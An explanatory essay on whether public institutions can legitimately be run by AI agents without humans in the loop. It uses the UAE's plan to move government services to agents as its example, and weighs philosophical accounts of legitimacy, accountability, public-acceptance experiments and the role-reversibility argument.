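# Whether institutions that serve the public can legitimately be run without humans in the loop

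## The institutions in question and the places a human can hold in them

An institution that serves the public can be an agency, a court, a company or a charity, so long as its decisions affect members of the public who deal with it. For most of the history of such institutions, people made or at least approved these decisions. Governments and companies now propose to let AI systems decide cases, manage services and run whole firms, with no person approving each decision. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration study whether such an institution can be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make decisions that bind or seriously affect others. The question is also a practical one in the United Arab Emirates, where the government has set a deadline.

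### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or databases. For example, instead of explaining how to renew a passport, as a chatbot can, an agent can fill in the form, pay the fee and follow the application until the passport arrives. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), an account of the cabinet meeting by the state news agency WAM, quotes Sheikh Mohammed as giving the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they implement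 the new standards.

The first agents, launched in May, were more modest than that. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they help with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and the customer service agent gives human staff quicker access to information. On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. The targets in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) include AI support for 50% of operations, services and procedures, a reduction of at least half in operation times, and a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government output. It is unclear what a 90% gain in accuracy would mean for a service that already gets most cases right. The cabinet also reviewed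 the rollout of Mira, an agent that the public will be able to use from March 2027.

Officials have described the human role in ways that are hard to reconcile. In April Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models can run a series of actions "without human intervention". He was describing what the models can do, and did not say that the government would let them do it everywhere. But he also wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*). By June Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's national committee, was saying that agentic AI "does not replace people" (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). The principle at an August workshop for federal officials was "human leads, AI enables" (WAM, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal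 Government*, 2026).

The Arabic wording also changed between April and June. The April announcement in Emarat Al Youm's *محمد بن راشد يعلن منظومة حكومية جديدة للتحول إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes models as self-executing and self-directing. In Emarat Al Youm's *القرقاوي* (2026), from June, the Arabic name of Al Gergawi's committee translates as the committee for "assistive" AI, while its English name still has "agentic". This might only be a search for a better Arabic word, but it gives readers of the two languages rather different ideas of the same project.

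The 50% figure doesn't resolve this, because it depends on what counts. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government could reach 50% if the figure covers services in which AI assists. He thought problems of trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The government could therefore meet its target whether officials still decide nearly every case or only a few.

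Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave the most specific account in October. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he said officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The government was not considering the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. He also drew a "red line" at any decision by an agent that would affect a person's livelihood. In Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), he gave passport renewal as his example of a low-risk task.

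The red line is in tension with the plans for Mira. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) includes issuing and renewing work permits in Mira's initial focus, and few official decisions affect a livelihood more directly than refusing a work permit. The two could be reconciled if Mira collected the papers and left the decision to an official; Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) notes that some procedures may still need the government body to step in. Alternatively, an agent might have the power to grant a permit but not to refuse one, and applicants would have good reason to want to know which arrangement applies.

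Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan reckless within days of the announcement, without waiting for these details. They argue that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one person. They also say that because an agent decides in a sequence of steps, nobody can trace the cause of a harm by the time it shows, and that citizens must prove their innocence to a machine when the state ought to justify itself to them. They imagine a single mother whose childcare benefits an agent has frozen, and whose appeal takes her from one automated system to another without reaching a person.

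Their evidence comes from older automated systems in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, each confined to one agency or programme. They argue that using agents across half a government would make the same failures worse. They also apply the phrase "without human intervention" to the plan itself, although Sheikh Mohammed used it to describe the models' abilities. This is one possible reading of the plan, based on the published statements.

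### Five places for a human

Much of this dispute depends on which human the speakers mean. A human can set the rules under which an institution decides, apply them to decide a case, review that decision before it takes effect, hear an appeal from the person affected, or answer for what the institution does as its owner or head.

Licence renewal shows how much these places differ. *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* (Lacsina, 2025) describes AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's government app, TAMM. AutoGov can renew a licence without the holder having to log in or remember the date, and it lets users choose how much of the work to automate. Suppose, for simplicity, that a driver qualifies for renewal with a recent eye test and no unpaid fines. The table sets out two imaginary ways of running the service.

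| Place | Only the decider is missing | Nobody is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the rules | Officials write the conditions for renewal | An agent rewrites the conditions as results come in |
| Deciding the case | Software checks the record, then renews or proposes a refusal | An agent does the same |
| Reviewing before effect | A clerk reads every proposed refusal before it goes out | A second agent checks the first |
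| Hearing the appeal | An officer hears the driver and can reverse the refusal | A third agent rereads the file |
| Owning and answering | A minister answers for the licensing office | No person owns or runs the licensing body |

People could describe both services as having "no human in the loop", since in both a driver can get a new licence that no official has looked at. The services differ when something goes wrong, such as when the database still lists a fine that the driver paid last year. In the first service, a clerk might notice the error before the refusal goes out, an officer can correct it afterwards, and a minister has to explain why the database was out of date. In the second, the driver has no one to talk to at any stage, and no one is responsible for finding out whether other drivers had the same problem.

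Real institutions mostly fall between the two columns. The UAE cabinet has an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers still set the rules, but how much of the judgement remains theirs will depend on how often they depart from the advice. Albania's AI system for public procurement concerns the decider's place, and Delaware's proposed AI company concerns the owner's.

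An agent can also do a great deal of work without taking any of the five places. Mira finds the right service for a user, completes the steps and follows up with the departments concerned. This is clerical work done for the applicant, and a human official could still decide every case. So we can't tell whether a human decides just from knowing that an agent "handles" a service.

### In the loop and on the loop

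The usual terms cover only some of these places. A human is in the loop if they decide or approve each case before the decision takes effect, so only the decider and the reviewer are in the loop. Al Olama compared the permissions for government agents to the "maker and checker" rules in banks, under which one employee prepares a transaction and another has to approve it. A decision about a person is fully automated if it takes effect without any human having considered that case. A right of appeal doesn't change this, because the appeal comes after the decision has taken effect. In the first version of the licence service, the renewals are therefore fully automated and the refusals are not.

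A human on the loop watches the system as it runs and can stop or correct it, but does not approve each case. The UAE's "control tower" is at least a step towards this. Every federal AI agent has to connect to the tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning, and both humans and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. The human auditors are fully on the loop only if they can halt an agent in time. Yalda Aoukar, an investor whom Gulf News quoted alongside Al Olama, asked what happens when an agent acts at machine speed, before a human could realistically step in. Someone might reverse a mistaken licence renewal the next day, but a payment to the wrong account or a cancelled residence permit may be much harder to undo.

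### Answering for what an institution does

Accountability belongs mainly to the owner's place. The standard account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a single official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional body or the public at large.

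Each element can be missing while the others are in place. An office that publishes a full account of its errors is transparent, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody has the power to question it. An office that an ombudsman investigates is not accountable in this sense either if it can ignore the findings without consequences.

Al Olama has said that when something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the agent is responsible, not the agent. This settles who the actor is and stops a ministry from blaming its software. The cabinet also made each minister or head of entity the leader of the team that brings in the agents, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). The control tower's logs could help with the explanation. A citizen with a complaint still needs a forum, a body outside the ministry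 that can read the logs, ask why, and impose a penalty or order a remedy.

### Why private firms are included

State agencies differ from private firms in ways that may well justify stricter demands on the state. A state can compel people, and a resident who dislikes the passport office cannot use another one, whereas a customer can often leave a bank. Voters or rulers choose ministers, while shareholders choose directors.

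But a person can lose much the same things to a public or a private institution. A bank that closes an account or an insurer that rejects a claim can do as much damage as a benefits office, and switching firms helps little if the others rely on similar software or the same records. The two sectors are also hard to separate. TAMM offers more than 1,100 public and private services in one app, with a bank among its partners. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that FedAI took on 17 national and international partners in November. Firms will therefore supply part of what the state runs on. Dubai has also started a parallel drive to bring AI agents into private companies, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s 50% agentic AI goal explained* (2026). A test that applied only to ministries would miss many decisions people have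 reason to worry about, and a government could escape it by contracting a service out.

### The order of the questions

Someone judging a particular institution can begin by noting who, if anyone, is in each of the five places. It is best to do this separately for favourable decisions and for adverse ones, which take something from a person or refuse what they asked for. The licence office above would get different entries for the two.

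The next question is what gives an institution the right to decide, whether a person or software makes the decision. This comes before any comparison of error rates because a stranger who guessed every licence application correctly would still have no authority to issue licences. A related question is whether decision-makers must be subject to the same kinds of decisions themselves. If they must, software cannot be the decision-maker however well it performs, and much of the later evidence loses its importance.

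If software is not ruled out at that point, much depends on evidence about whether human staff in fact keep institutions from doing harm. If they seldom do, removing them sacrifices less protection than critics fear. It also matters who answers for harm that happens anyway. The next things to consider are the error rates of officials and automated systems, whether human reviewers catch mistakes, and how AI agents have behaved when put in charge of a business.

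The law comes last in this order, although readers who only need to know whether a project may go ahead next month can start there. Legislators can permit an institution that has no good claim to make decisions or forbid one that would have served people well, so a lawyer's approval doesn't settle the earlier questions.

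## What makes an institution legitimate

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish deciding well from having the right to decide. They give the example of an excellent investor whose friend spends on impulse and likes risky investments. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but this gives the investor no right to take it over. They argue that writers on automated decisions often overlook this distinction and call a system legitimate because the public accepts it, or because it is fair, accurate or efficient.

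Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in separating three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it and what they use it for. Legitimacy concerns who holds the power, such as why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions and Joe may not. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how she sets them. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron have argued that automation undermines the legitimacy of government agencies because officials don't understand their systems and the systems make many errors. Stone and Mittelstadt think an agency could fix both problems without showing why it, or the firm that built its software, should hold the power.

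Those who make the charge accept some of its limits. A legislature can grant a power on condition that its holder uses it fairly. An unfair decision then falls outside the grant, so bad performance can take away a right to decide even if good performance can't create one. Good results can also justify tolerating a power that has no right to rule. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it had good reason to enforce the law against murder. The charge also rests on the claim that good results can't by themselves make power legitimate. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think they can, and although that view may be wrong, it isn't a confusion.

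### Five accounts of the right to decide

The German sociologist Max Weber held that people obey modern states largely because they believe that the rules are legal and that officials appointed under them have the right to give orders. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarizes this as a belief in the propriety of rule-bound institutions. Because Weber was describing what people believe, a test of legitimacy based on his account must add that the belief is correct. Under that test, an institution has the right to make a decision if an authorized body enacted its rules, those rules assign it the decision, and it applies them to everyone alike.

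This account is largely compatible with machines making decisions, because Weber's ideal official keeps personal feeling out of the work and software has no feelings. The rules must still come from an authority with recognised power to enact them, which for now means people. A problem arises if the software doesn't apply those rules. Suppose a benefits regulation excuses claimants who miss an appointment for "good cause". A model trained on ten years of past decisions might match the caseworkers' decisions nearly every time, but it would be applying a pattern in their behaviour, including their prejudices, that no legislature enacted.

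Consent theorists start from each person's freedom to direct their own life. Power over someone interferes with that freedom unless they chose to submit to it, and the choice counts only if they knew what they were agreeing to and had a reasonable alternative. These conditions don't require the other party to be human. If an investor lets software manage her savings, understands the terms, and could have gone to a broker instead, her consent is as valid as it would be with a human manager.

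Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fail both conditions for valid consent. People may not know that a system is deciding about them, or may be unable to understand it. They may also lack an alternative. A defendant has only one court, every firm in a sector may use similar systems, and the one school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so they are the most likely to live under systems they never validly agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems.

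An institution could provide an alternative by letting anyone who asks have a human decide their case, as long as the wait isn't too long for people to choose it. This would help a bank more than a benefits agency, because a claimant who picks the human caseworker has agreed to the caseworker but not to the agency's power over her. Hardly anyone has consented to a state agency in the required sense, whether or not it uses software.

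The American philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality and religion, so a state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Its defenders must justify those essentials by public reasons, which citizens can share despite their disagreements, such as equal basic liberties or uncontroversial science. Reuben Binns, who writes on algorithmic accountability, has suggested holding algorithmic decisions to a similar standard.

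Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that shared reasons would settle enough questions. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can be set cautiously, which keeps people in jail who would have done no harm, or leniently, which releases some who go on to commit crimes. Reasonable people weigh public safety against lost jobs and damaged families differently, so any setting is open to reasonable objection. Rawls himself required public reason only for constitutional fundamentals. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that it might work for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, or within a group that already shares many beliefs, such as some professions.

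Public reason tests the justification for a rule, whoever drafted it. An agent could therefore write a rule and decide cases under it, if people could justify both. But Rawls also expects reasonable people to propose only rules that they would endorse for themselves. Software doesn't live under the rules it proposes, so this is at least some reason to keep humans in the rule-setter's place. (Role-reversibility, the principle that judge and judged could have changed places, is a stronger demand and needs an argument of its own.)

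Defenders of democratic authorisation, such as the philosopher Niko Kolodny, see the problem as one of equality. Living together always limits people's freedom, but they can object to some people deciding for the rest. Democracy addresses this objection by giving each citizen equal influence. Citizens choose representatives for their policies, hold them to those policies and can contest their decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this the most promising account for automated systems, because it can work even where disagreement never ends. The public wouldn't have to vote on technical details. A parliament authorises insurers and bans discrimination but leaves insurers to set individual premiums, and it could set limits on automated decisions in the same way.

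On this account, software can make the decisions, but humans have to set the rules, the institution's head has to answer to voters or their representatives, and appeals have to go to a body that also answers to them. But an old mandate doesn't automatically cover a new system. When US courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, its maker Northpointe gained influence over pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt say that such a change creates a new power relation, which needs its own authorisation. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that German constitutional law goes further. Apart from exceptions that need explicit justification, only officials whose appointments trace back through the government to parliament may exercise state power, and it isn't obvious how an AI agent could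 hold such a post.

The account helps less in judging the United Arab Emirates' plan, because the country's rulers are hereditary and its ministries fall short of equal influence whether officials or AI agents decide the cases.

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, asks whether the case for democracy would survive an ideal AI ruler that governs by its own excellent judgement of the common good. If democracy matters only for its results, and the machine reliably gets better ones, people would have a duty to hand over power. The argument from equality also weakens, because the machine isn't a fellow citizen with a higher rank. People might still feel alienated from laws that didn't come from their own agency, but Lechterman is unsure how much this weighs against a large reduction in injustice. The equality argument is stronger against today's systems, because the people who own, design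 and configure them gain the power that officials or voters lose.

Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) treats authority as a service. It starts from the reasons a person already has, such as a patient's reason to take the right dose of a medicine. Someone has authority over her if she would act on those reasons better by following that person's directives than by using her own judgement. She should then follow the directive instead of weighing those reasons again. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. He can use this exception to answer the example of the impulsive friend, since running one's own finances may well be such a matter.

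Raz's main test doesn't require a human in any of the five places. If a program works out a taxpayer's liabilities better than the taxpayer does, it could have authority over the taxpayer on that question. But Raz also held that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what the subject should do, and it is debatable whether software has views. A ministry could probably meet this requirement by adopting the program's output as its own.

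A harder problem is that Raz's account fits instructions better than refusals. An agency that rejects a claim for housing benefit is settling a dispute between the claimant and the taxpayers, as an arbitrator would, rather than telling her how to act on her own reasons. It could claim authority over her only if she had good reason to let it settle such disputes, even when she loses. Someone also has to establish that the software serves people better, which depends partly on error rates, and keep checking that this is true for people like her and not only on average. The institution's owner or head is the natural person to do this.

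### Danaher's argument from opacity

All five accounts allow software to replace the human decider in some cases. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher gives an argument that would rule out much of this. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and limit what people can do, whether or not a human remains in or on the loop. His concern is opacity, that people can't understand how such systems reach their results. He sets aside the separate worry that they collect data in secret.

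Danaher adapts an argument by David Estlund about rule by the wise. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this because rulers must be able to justify their procedures in terms that other people can understand. Danaher puts algorithms where Estlund had the wise:

1. Legitimate procedures for making decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
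2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the system's directions. He thinks that if software selects a taxpayer for an audit, it is not enough for her to know the system's aim. To respect her as an equal, the state must let her examine and challenge the factors behind the choice. He doubts that better design will usually make this possible, because firms and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each program depends on many others.

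Danaher concludes that algocracy threatens legitimacy, but he doesn't claim that it is always illegitimate. He thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures. He grants that algorithms could catch tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and that careful designers might make algorithms less biased than officials.

The first premise is the weakest part of the argument. When a caseworker refuses a claim, the claimant often can't tell why, and the caseworker may not fully know either. On a strict reading of the premise, much of human government would be illegitimate. A looser reading would allow some software, such as a benefits calculator that applies published rules and shows its working. Danaher also points out that putting a human in the loop does little about opacity if that person can't interpret the output. His argument is therefore an objection to systems nobody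 can understand, whether or not a human approves each decision.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads the government to breach its duties to the public and violate the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need a different ground for their objection.

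A lottery for school places supports his point about opacity. Nobody can say why one child's number came up, but parents have no complaint if the school promised a fair draw and they can check that it held one. If the head teacher chose the children herself, she would owe parents her reasons, and they could justly complain if she refused to give them.

It is harder to accept that the duties lose their force when software decides. Even if the software owes a claimant nothing, the minister who installed it still owes her whatever he owed her before. Lazar, whose view Abiri adopts, places the duty of explanation on those who design and deploy such systems. If automating a decision removed the duty to explain it, officials would have a reason to automate any decision that was awkward to explain.

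Volkov's claim applies best to an institution with nobody in any of the five places, because no one is left to breach a duty. This hardly counts in the institution's favour, since the claimant still has no explanation and now has nobody to ask for one. Volkov could agree, because he is looking for a better reason to call algocracy illegitimate, and a good candidate is that nobody owes the claimant anything. To address Danaher's worry, the institution would then need a human who answers for it, and perhaps one who can give reasons on appeal, more than a human who decides every case.

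### Whether people accept machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on whether people regard automated decisions as fair. A large sample of people in the United States read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a sentencing and rated how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants rated human judges as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and an algorithmic judge that offered a hearing could seem as fair as a human judge who didn't. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and algorithmic judges than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person or gave them a say.

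*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid court, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The human's review was either thorough or brief, according to NJB's notice for a seminar on the work. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, the hybrid court closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human did very little. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment with 264 participants, also found that full automation lowers perceived fairness.

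Survey answers vary widely by question and country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42% of Americans found automated risk assessment acceptable for parole and 56% did not. It also describes a 2024 US study in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China.

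Acceptance matters in practice. People obey the law partly because they think it fair, so a court the public distrusts may struggle to do its work. Public anger can also force an institution to change. But the public can be wrong about who deserves its trust, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their scandals. The hybrid court shows this danger, since an institution could win people over with a human reviewer who barely looks at the cases, which Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

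People's dislike of machines doesn't prove that machines lack the right to decide. *Robophobia*, a law review article, argues that people are biased against non-human deciders and that this bias harms people, for example if they reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident. If people prefer human deciders mainly because they believe humans are more accurate, better software could change that preference without changing who authorised the software to judge anyone.

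An experiment that Engel describes suggests that people may want a say mostly for the sake of results. Participants earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to pay a 30% tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by a vote instead of at random. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most of them also believed, correctly, that the others would choose recipients they liked, and Engel concludes that they wanted the vote to steer the money. This is evidence about what people care about, so a defender of democratic authorisation can still say that the participants were entitled to the vote.

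### How a benefits agency differs from a shop

A shop without staff raises few of these problems. The owner has a right to sell the goods, and a customer who dislikes the automatic till can shop elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers of this kind, such as a firm's power to hire within the law, already get their legitimacy from the state that made the law. They ask for a new justification only where automation changes who holds a power or what they can do with it.

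A benefits agency can demand money back from a claimant and use the courts to get it. It has no competitors, and she can't do without it because she needs the money to live on. State institutions usually combine coercion, monopoly and the lack of an exit, but an institution can have some of these features without the others. A public museum with automatic ticket gates coerces almost nobody. Banks that rely on software don't use force either, but they can leave a rejected customer with no exit. A private company that assesses disability claims for the government has the state's coercive power behind its decisions. It is therefore more useful to ask what would happen to someone who refused to deal with an institution than who owns it.

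Large online platforms are a hard case because they coerce nobody but are difficult to avoid. Some have copied the procedures of public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and gives reasons, like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having this much power over public speech. He would bring the platforms' rules under public law and give the people affected by those rules ways to contest and shape them.

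When people can easily leave an institution, their consent can provide most of its legitimacy, and the only human it needs may be an owner who answers to the ordinary law. As leaving gets harder, the case for democratic authorisation gets stronger, and so does the need for people who set the rules and for appeals that reach a publicly accountable body. The table shows where each account of legitimacy requires a human.

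| Account | What gives the right to decide | Where it needs a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial rules (Weber) | Valid rules that apply to everyone alike | Setting the rules |
| Consent | Informed agreement, with a reasonable alternative | Nowhere in principle; a human decider on request can provide the alternative |
| Public reason (Rawls) | A justification that no reasonable person would reject | Probably setting the rules |
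| Democratic authorisation | Citizens' equal influence | Setting the rules; owning and answering; an appeal body that answers to voters |
| Authority as a service (Raz) | People act better on their own reasons by following it | Nowhere in principle; in practice an owner who checks that it serves them better |

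## Whether those who decide must be open to the same decisions

None of the five accounts of legitimacy requires a human to decide each case. Some legal scholars think these accounts overlook shared vulnerability, the condition in which those who decide can suffer the same kinds of harm as those they decide about. A judge who sends people to prison could go to prison herself, and a caseworker who stops a benefit may one day need to claim it, but software can neither go to prison nor need a benefit. If legitimacy depends on shared vulnerability, software can't legitimately replace the judge, however accurate it becomes.

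### Hume and Hart on mutual restraint

The idea comes from an older question about why people need rules of justice at all. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing in justice. He saw justice as a set of rules that people of roughly equal strength keep because each gains from the others' restraint.

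The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He traced the rules against violence in lasting societies to some plain facts about human beings. People are vulnerable to attack. They are also roughly equal, since nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest must sleep. Each person therefore has a reason to accept limits if the others do too. Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. If humans had shells that protected them from one another's attacks, the most obvious reason for forbidding violence would disappear.

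Software in a benefits office is a little like Hart's creature with a shell, because claimants can't hurt it and it gains nothing from their restraint. But both philosophers were explaining why people who can hurt each other would agree on rules, not who may judge. Their explanation doesn't show that those people must be able to hurt whoever applies the rules. Two neighbours could ask a stranger from another country to settle their dispute, and the stranger might do it well even though neither neighbour could hurt the stranger.

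Other writers on vulnerability don't require it to be mutual. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a tradition in which duties arise because some people are exposed to harm from others. On this view, a claimant's exposure is enough to create duties towards her, even if the official is exposed to nothing. Making shared vulnerability a condition of legitimacy requires a further argument, and the best-known one starts from democracy.

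### The argument from self-rule

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, begin by setting aside the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch mistakes which machines miss. They find it plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. So they suppose that machines decide more accurately than people and look for a reason to keep humans anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

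1. In a democracy citizens rule themselves, so they are jointly responsible for the judgements that courts make in their name.
2. A judgement is self-rule only if both sides can see it as something that "we" do to ourselves. The judge must be able to say that we chose these limits, and someone else happens to be answering to them today. The defendant must be able to say that we run this process, and someone else happens to be running it today.
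3. They can say this truthfully only if they could have changed places.
4. A machine could never have been the defendant, and the defendant could never have been the machine.
5. So a machine's judgement is not self-rule, however accurate it is.

Role-reversibility is the requirement that the judge and the person judged could have changed places. A judge who thinks "there but for the grace of God go I" may take more care, and evidence can test whether this happens. Proponents of role-reversibility also think it has value in itself, even if it never makes a decision more accurate, and this is the claim that matters for legitimacy.

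Their main example is the criminal jury. Ordinary people judge someone from the same public and then go home, and any of them might be on trial next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim, at least in any strong sense, that it is why juries came into being. In a 2019 review of the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes their view that jurors respond to the act of judging as humans and not as officials. A professional judge might reach the same verdict, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that using a jury is also a way to acknowledge the toll that judgement takes on people, and that it makes the trial a democratic act.

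Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. Their objection is therefore to any judge, human or machine, who could not also be a defendant.

Greater accuracy alone wouldn't answer this objection. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) describes role-reversibility as a reason to keep human judgement in some areas even if machines become clearly better by every utilitarian measure. A critic can reply that other reasons may outweigh this one. For example, if an automated court would convict far fewer innocent people, those wrongly convicted by a jury would have a strong claim against anyone who kept the jury for the sake of self-rule.

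Self-rule may not require the person who applies a rule to be subject to it. Sparks and Jayaram, who write on automating the administration of law, mention cameras that issue tickets to drivers who run red lights. A camera can't get a ticket, but drivers can still say that they chose the rule and chose to enforce it this way, and the legislators who voted for the cameras have to pay their own fines. If this is self-rule, a democracy that set up an automated court by law and made every citizen subject to it would seem to be ruling itself too.

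Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the camera doesn't exercise judgement, because whether a car crossed the line is a matter of fact. But whoever decides whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment must partly decide what the rule should mean for her, and so is partly governing her. This is a good answer, but it limits the principle to decisions that require judgement.

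Discretion can also count against the human official. Sparks and Jayaram discuss automation in terms of republicanism, the view in political philosophy that nobody should live at the mercy of another person's will, and they treat human discretion as something that needs justification. A claimant whose rent money depends on a caseworker's mood is hardly the caseworker's equal at that moment, even if they might later swap places.

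### Human deciders who fail the test

Several human institutions that most people accept don't satisfy role-reversibility. An asylum officer decides whether to send someone back to a country where she may face torture. The officer is normally a citizen of the state he works for, so it can't deport him, and the applicant isn't eligible for his job. In a youth court, neither the judge nor a twelve-year-old defendant could take the other's role. Even juries satisfy role-reversibility only imperfectly. In the United States, foreign residents can stand trial but can't serve as jurors, and many states exclude people with felony convictions from juries.

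The children's case has a fairly good answer, because the roles reverse over a lifetime. Every judge was once a child, and most children will be eligible for jury service or the bench. In some American teen courts, young people judge other young people for minor offences, but few would say an adult judge lacks the right to hear those cases.

The asylum case is harder. A defender of the principle could say that the officer only has to be open to the same kinds of harm as the applicant, since he too can be injured, lose his home and fear for his children. This looser version accepts human officers and still excludes software, but it gives up the claim that the officer and the applicant could have changed places, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson used to get from self-rule to their conclusion. It relies instead on the claim that a decider should know from experience what harm is like.

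The defender could instead accept that asylum decisions are less legitimate than criminal trials, because the applicant has no say in the laws that bind her. States partly make up for this with lawyers, interpreters, written reasons and appeals. If these safeguards can make a one-sided human decision acceptable, they might do the same for an automated one. But a state can hardly avoid one-sidedness in asylum cases, since its officers already belong to it, although it could recruit more former refugees. A criminal court that replaced its jurors with software would be choosing a one-sidedness it could have avoided, so it would need a stronger justification.

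The claim that two people "could have" changed places is also vague. Xu and colleagues describe a distinction between inherent vulnerability, which everyone has because they have a body and depend on others, and situational vulnerability, which comes from circumstances such as poverty or discrimination. A wealthy judge who hears eviction cases shares the first kind with the tenants but little of the second. If inherent vulnerability is enough, every human qualifies to decide, including many who have no idea what eviction is like. If deciders must share the situation, much of the judiciary is disqualified, as is the software.

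### An AI with something to lose

Suppose a court could fine its AI judge, or delete it after a certain number of wrongful convictions. This might make the company that built it more careful, but it wouldn't put the AI in the defendant's position. Role-reversibility is about whether a judge could herself stand trial for a crime such as burglary, which is independent of whether she could be dismissed for judging badly.

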